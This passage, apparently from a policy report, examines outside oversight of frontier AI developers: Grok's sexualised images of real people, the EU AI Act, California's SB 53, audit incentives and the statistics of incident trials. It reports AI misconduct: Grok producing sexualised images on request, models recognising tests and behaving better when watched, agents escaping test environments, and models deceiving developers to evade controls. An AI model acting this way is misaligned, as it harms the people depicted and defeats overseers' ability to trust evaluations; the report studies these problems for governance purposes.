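Regulators got a much faster response from X, the social network in the same group as the AI developer xAI. In the last days of 2025, users began asking xAI's Grok to undress women and children in photographs that other people had posted on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

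| Date in January 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 | India orders X to remove the material and report back within 72 hours |
| 9 | X limits Grok's image tools on the network to paying users |
| 10–11 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opens a formal investigation |
| 14 | California opens an investigation; X says it will stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes |
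| 26 | The European Commission opens an investigation |

X announced its main restriction 12 days after India's order. So many governments, campaigners and users were complaining at once that we can't tell which of them mattered most. The first restriction came before any of the formal investigations in the table, so the threat of action may have been enough to prompt it.

Grok continued to make sexualised images of real people after the main restriction. Reuters reporters tested it with photographs of themselves and colleagues, often telling it that the person pictured hadn't consented. It produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 later in the month. Grok's public account on X was by then producing fewer of these images, so the restriction seems to have reduced the most visible harm but left Grok able to make similar images in private.

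Grok was an easier case for regulators than OpenAI's internal testing. Anyone could see Grok's images and repeat the test, and a country could block the product without the company's help. X could also restrict one feature and keep selling the rest. When a model is dangerous during internal testing, outsiders see nothing until something goes wrong, and blocking the developer's website wouldn't stop the testing.

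### Which outside checks are compulsory?

The European Union has the broadest powers over frontier models. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to test it, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

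The Act doesn't require a yearly audit. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they should use independent evaluators for their riskiest models. They are exempt in some cases, such as when they can't find a qualified evaluator, which may happen often in such a small field.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. They must also disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but the law might still not cover an attack that only steals data from another company.

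| Rule | Status in November 2026 | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 | The Commission or its experts can test a model |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Oversight by a new state office |
| Illinois law | Audits begin in 2028 | Annual audit |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | External auditor |

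These laws have already changed what OpenAI puts in writing, though not clearly for the better. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the European code. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of OpenAI's older safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI commits to working with outside testers in the older policy, but says only that it "may solicit and obtain input" in the new one. The new policy also mostly covers models that OpenAI releases, while the older one includes models it uses internally.

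Both documents remain in effect, so OpenAI hasn't necessarily become less careful. But SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking the framework it publishes to comply with the law, which gives OpenAI a reason to promise less in that framework. Without a penalty, though, a promise may have little effect, as the older policy shows. OpenAI said in that policy that it would specify safeguards for models with critical capabilities before any model reached that level, but it classified Astra as critical in cybersecurity before it had updated the policy.

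New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois goes further and will require annual audits from 2028. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that the value of those audits will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors and whether anyone repeats their tests.

Two California bills concern auditors and certifiers. AB 1405 provides for a public register of AI auditors and rules on their conduct. As first introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. This protection would have given developers a reason to seek certification, but also a reason to prefer a lenient certifier, much as food retailers had little reason to insist on careful audits.

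The federal government has relied on a voluntary accord, which President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026. It commits the companies to "robust internal controls" and also covers an external auditor and a board committee. CBS News reports that Trump has opposed a slowdown in AI development and in 2025 signed an order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. The companies may therefore have signed partly to avoid stricter rules.

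OpenAI linked its November agreements with outside assessors to the accord. But before the accord, Sam Altman had promised to let evaluators in, so OpenAI might have made similar agreements without it.

No law requires the companies to keep their promises under the accord, but California's lawsuit may offer an indirect way to enforce them. The state argues that OpenAI's public assurances about safety are deceptive business practices. If that argument succeeds, a company that advertises robust controls it doesn't have could face a similar claim. Its lawyers might then advise it to improve the controls or to stop describing them in public.

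## How far does evidence from other industries apply to AI developers?

The annual audits that Illinois will require and the external auditor in the White House accord both follow a model from older industries. Some features of those industries helped outside checks work, while others only helped researchers measure the effect. AI developers lack several features of each kind.

When AI development lacks a feature that other industries have, the gap matters more if outside checks need that feature to work than if researchers need it only to measure the checks' effect. Outside checks could work well at five companies even if comparing their accident rates could never prove it. But the checks may fail if overseers don't understand the work or have no standard to apply.

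| Feature | Example from another industry | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, countable harms | Workplace injuries in California | Many small incidents, without a shared definition |
| Agreed standards | Pollution limits in Gujarat | Mostly rules about process |
| Overseers who understand the work | Federal bank examiners | A few hundred specialists worldwide |
| Liability that reaches the owners | Clean-up costs before *Bestfoods* | For ordinary harm, but not for a catastrophe |
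| Many comparable firms | 473 plants in the Gujarat trial | About five |
| Slow-changing technology | Textile mills | New models every few months |

### Standards, overseers and liability

Gujarat's auditors compared each reading with a legal limit. Aviation standards limit catastrophic failures to one in a billion, but no major jurisdiction has set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026). Almost all existing AI standards are about process. An auditor can confirm that a developer tested a model's hacking skills, but can judge whether the result is too dangerous only by the developer's own policy, which the developer can rewrite.

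Experts also disagree more about what to measure for AI than for a clinical trial or an aircraft, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a proposal to make AI developers show that their risks stay below fixed limits, as nuclear operators must. Someone would first have to choose the limits and find a reliable way to measure the risks.

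*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the lack of agreed measures strengthens the case for supervisors with broad discretion, because nobody yet knows which fixed rules to write. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a supervisor's judgement is lenient or reasonable. In banking, researchers could detect state examiners' leniency only by comparing their ratings with those that federal examiners gave the same banks under the same rules.

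Governments tend to do more of the auditing themselves where accidents could badly hurt outsiders, where the risks are uncertain, and where checking a company's claims is expensive or involves sensitive information. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in a comparison of nine auditing systems, nearly all of them American. Public bodies were heavily involved in aviation safety and in cybersecurity at nuclear plants, while private auditors did most of the checking of radio devices.

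Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that governments take part directly in the most dangerous tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could audit a developer's management and security under public oversight. But the comparison covers who does the auditing, and the researchers say they didn't measure how well the auditing works. It shows what would be normal for an industry like AI, which may not be safest.

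By their rough estimate, a public body would need hundreds of staff for this. The US had about 1,800 people auditing aviation safety, equivalent to 600 to 900 when scaled to the size of the American AI industry in 2024. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes together probably had only a few hundred people evaluating frontier AI.

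Hiring more supervisors will be difficult because AI companies pay much better. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, warns that the gap in pay and expertise could also make supervisors too deferential to the companies. He thinks governments can still attract good people by letting them make real decisions in the public interest.

The small number of AI developers makes them easier to supervise. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight most important banks, according to the LessWrong essay. Teams of that size at five AI developers would need only 75 to 100 people, plus specialists to run the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with so few companies, government assessments could be faster than building a private industry of assessors. The plan it reviews would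 require CAISI, a US agency, to test each frontier model before release, but the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline, which would happen often if the agency were understaffed.

Liability gives AI developers' owners a reason to prevent ordinary harm, as Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement shows. It gives them much less reason to prevent a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth. Airlines have an extra incentive to be safe because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, far fewer people would fly if flying were dangerous. An airline's passengers are the people most at risk, whereas the victims of an AI agent's attack may never have bought anything from its developer.

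### How long would a trial take?

Suppose researchers want to know whether embedded evaluators reduce serious incidents. They send evaluators to some developers, chosen by lottery, and count the incidents at all of them. If incidents happen independently, a standard formula gives the amount of observation that each group needs:

T = 7.84 × (r₁ + r₂) ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

T is in company-years, so three companies observed for two years count as six. The yearly number of incidents per company is r₁ without evaluators and r₂ with them. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which corresponds to 5% significance and 80% power. This means evaluators who had no effect would have a 5% chance of seeming to make a difference, and evaluators who worked as well as expected would have an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result. Medical researchers use the same formula, for example in *Effect of household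 water treatment with chlorine on diarrhea among children*, a trial in Ethiopia.

If the evaluators halve the number of incidents, the formula simplifies to about 47 ÷ r₁. The last column below assumes six developers, three in each group.

| Incidents per company per year, without and with evaluators | Company-years per group | Length of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 24 | 8 years |
| 0.1 and 0.05 | 470 | 157 years |

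In both cases, researchers need about 47 incidents in one group and 24 in the other before they can be reasonably confident that the difference isn't due to chance. If each company has a serious accident once a decade, six companies would take about 150 years to have that many, and it would be unacceptable to wait for some 70 serious accidents to find out whether a precaution works.

Even the eight-year trial is too optimistic, because it assumes that all developers start with the same underlying risk. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give a formula that allows for differences between sites, which here are companies:

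c = 1 + 7.84 × [(r₁ + r₂) ÷ y + k²(r₁² + r₂²)] ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

Here c is the number of companies in each group, y is the number of years researchers observe each one, and k is the standard deviation of companies' underlying incident rates divided by their average. A longer trial shrinks the part of the formula that contains y, but not the part that contains k. If k is 0.5, researchers would need about 11 companies in each group to detect a halving of incidents, however long the trial ran. With three in each group, they could expect to detect an effect only if evaluators prevented about 99% of incidents.

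Comparing each developer before and after the evaluators arrive would remove lasting differences between companies, but the technology would also change in the meantime. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and by September OpenAI was releasing GPT-6 Astra. If incidents then became rarer, either the evaluators or the new model might be the cause. This was less of a problem in the two-year pollution trial in Gujarat, because textile mills changed little in that time.

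Researchers can study some useful questions without many companies. For example, they could randomly assign public deadlines to some of a developer's reported flaws and compare the repair times with those for the rest. One company with a few hundred flaws could supply both groups. The result would show whether deadlines speed up repairs at that company, but not whether they prevent disasters.

### Counting near misses

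Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't, are more common than accidents. If every developer lost control of agents 80 times a year, the first formula would require only 0.6 company-years per group to detect a halving of that rate, or about ten weeks with three companies in each group. Eighty is roughly the count in California's complaint against OpenAI, though that count may cover a different period.

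That doesn't solve the problem of differences between companies. Near misses also often cluster. One badly isolated test environment might let agents escape 30 times in a week, and the formula would count these escapes as 30 separate pieces of evidence.

Companies would also have to count the same kinds of event. According to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), American nuclear plants must report many kinds of event that might precede an accident, even those that came nowhere near causing harm. The paper argues that an earlier definition of an AI incident does not give as clear a test. California's SB 53 leaves out most losses of control that hurt nobody.

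The number of reports also depends on how closely a company looks for problems and whether it fears punishment. In American aviation, NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the regulator, and another reporting system offers limited immunity from enforcement, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends separating reports from liability and having an independent body carry out investigations. But immunity can do harm if it lets a company avoid responsibility for a danger it repeatedly reported and never fixed.

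Near-miss reports are most useful for finding faults. A single well-investigated near miss can reveal a weakness that other developers share, and they don't need statistics to justify fixing it. But these investigations need trained people, whom the AI industry mostly lacks. The AI Incident Database covers incidents ranging from patrol robots that drove away homeless people to a helpline chatbot that gave diet advice to people with eating disorders, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that it has nothing like aviation's specialist teams. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that collecting reports doesn't reduce risk by itself.

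A fall in near misses may also be weak evidence of a fall in the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a developer has 100 near misses a year. Ninety are minor, each with a one in 10,000 chance of becoming a disaster, and ten are serious, each with a one in 100 chance. An evaluator who eliminates all the minor ones cuts near misses by 90% but the expected number of disasters by only about 8%. Researchers could correct for this if they knew which near misses were dangerous, but they would need some experience of disasters to find out.

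### Recognised tests, unreleased models and rivals

A factory can clean up before an inspector arrives, but taking a sample of its wastewater doesn't change what is in it. An AI model, however, may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Suppose a model misbehaves in one task in 1,000 during ordinary use, but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. An evaluator who runs 3,000 tests would then see no misbehaviour about 74% of the time, compared with 5% if the model couldn't recognise tests. Changing how the evaluator is paid wouldn't help, because the evaluator would already be reporting the results honestly.

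Volkswagen's diesel cars had a similar problem, since their software reduced emissions when it detected a laboratory test. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software, so people inside the company knew about it. But an AI model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it, so interviews with staff might reveal nothing. Measuring emissions on the road helped expose Volkswagen's deception. The equivalent for AI is studying records of what models do in ordinary use, which requires much deeper access than a test does.

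Harm can also happen before there is a product to certify, as it did at Hugging Face. According to the essay on continuous supervision, a model used internally for AI research might also undermine the safety of its successor. Wills argues that supervisors with access to internal information could discover new capabilities before the public does.

This makes the evidence on approving finished products, such as aircraft and breast implants, less relevant to AI than the evidence on inspecting factories and reactors while they run. Even the evidence on inspections has limits, because a model, unlike a reactor, can be copied and run elsewhere.

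A check on one developer can also affect its rivals, which can change the check's benefit and make it harder to measure. In the earlier model, a delay lowers one developer's chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. Suppose the delay also encourages a rival to rush, which raises the rival's chance by 0.6 points. The overall risk then falls by only about 0.4 points. But a researcher who compared the two companies would find a gap of 1.6 points and overestimate the delay's benefit by a factor of four.

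In other industries too, comparing a company with its competitors can make a safety policy look more useful than it was, because customers of a mill that closes for repairs can buy cloth from a dirtier one. This problem is more serious when there are only a few companies and each watches the others' releases closely. Such comparisons can also understate a policy's benefit. OSHA's press releases made other nearby workplaces safer, so comparing the named company with its neighbours would have made the policy look less useful than it was.

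Applying a check to every developer at once would reduce the incentive to rush, but researchers would have no comparison group, which was also a problem with nuclear peer review. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, consider industry bodies key to better safety in aviation and nuclear power, and think groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, which AI developers set up, could do similar work. But American nuclear companies must help pay for one another's accidents, while an AI developer might gain customers from a rival's accident. AI developers would have as strong a reason to police one another only if they expected one company's accident to bring strict rules for all of them.

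### Which findings might transfer anyway?

The older evidence from other industries may apply to AI developers because conflicts of interest don't depend on what a company makes. An auditor who needs a client's next contract has a reason to please that client, whether it runs a textile mill or trains AI models. The audits in Gujarat and those for global brands both fit this pattern.

Accounting has had similar scandals. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. Andersen was therefore auditing work it had helped to design, and it had consulting income to protect. Accenture's embedded evaluators are in a similar position because Accenture has a joint business with Anthropic.

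A finding is more likely to hold in a new industry if it has held in several unrelated ones. The findings on auditor pay are fairly consistent across industries, but the findings on ownership are not. Private-equity takeovers were followed by fewer injuries at factories and more deaths in nursing homes. We can't predict from either result what a new owner would do at an AI developer. The results probably differ because of who bears the consequences when safety slips, and that explanation is a more useful guide.

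The size of an effect is much harder to transfer. Gujarat's new system cut false reports by about 80%, but false reports had been common under the old system, and the new one relied on colleges to repeat simple measurements. Nobody has measured how often AI evaluators' reports are misleading. Paying fees from a central fund would also do little to make an evaluator like METR more independent, because it depends on developers for access rather than payment.

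Repeat checks may also be less effective for AI. Brundage and colleagues report that small differences in a model's version or a test's timing can change the results substantially. Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree, so a bonus for matching the second result would partly reward luck. Repeat checks would work better if the developer kept an unchanged copy of the model for retesting.

The published studies may also overstate how well inspections work, because the effects are easiest to measure where faults are visible and common, and inspectors probably do their best work there too. However, some AI faults, like those OpenAI says it repaired within a day, are unusually cheap to fix, while a mill that pollutes a river may have to buy new equipment. Outside checks could therefore achieve more at AI developers than in Gujarat when faults are this cheap to fix, and less when only a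 long delay would reduce the danger.

Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular way of paying AI auditors, because there is little evidence on the alternatives. Their caution is sensible, but it gives no reason to think that auditors that developers choose and pay would be more honest in AI than in other industries.

A better argument for letting developers choose their auditors is that they may show more to an auditor they trust. Suppose a chosen auditor finds 60% of serious faults and reports 70% of those, while an independent one finds 30% but reports 95% of those. The chosen auditor would report 42% of all serious faults and the independent one about 29%. This trade-off hardly existed in Gujarat, because an auditor could measure a chimney's smoke without the owner's trust. A legal right to see internal records would reduce the trade-off for AI. If that right let the independent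 auditor find half of all serious faults, the auditor would report about 48% of the total, compared with the chosen auditor's 42%.
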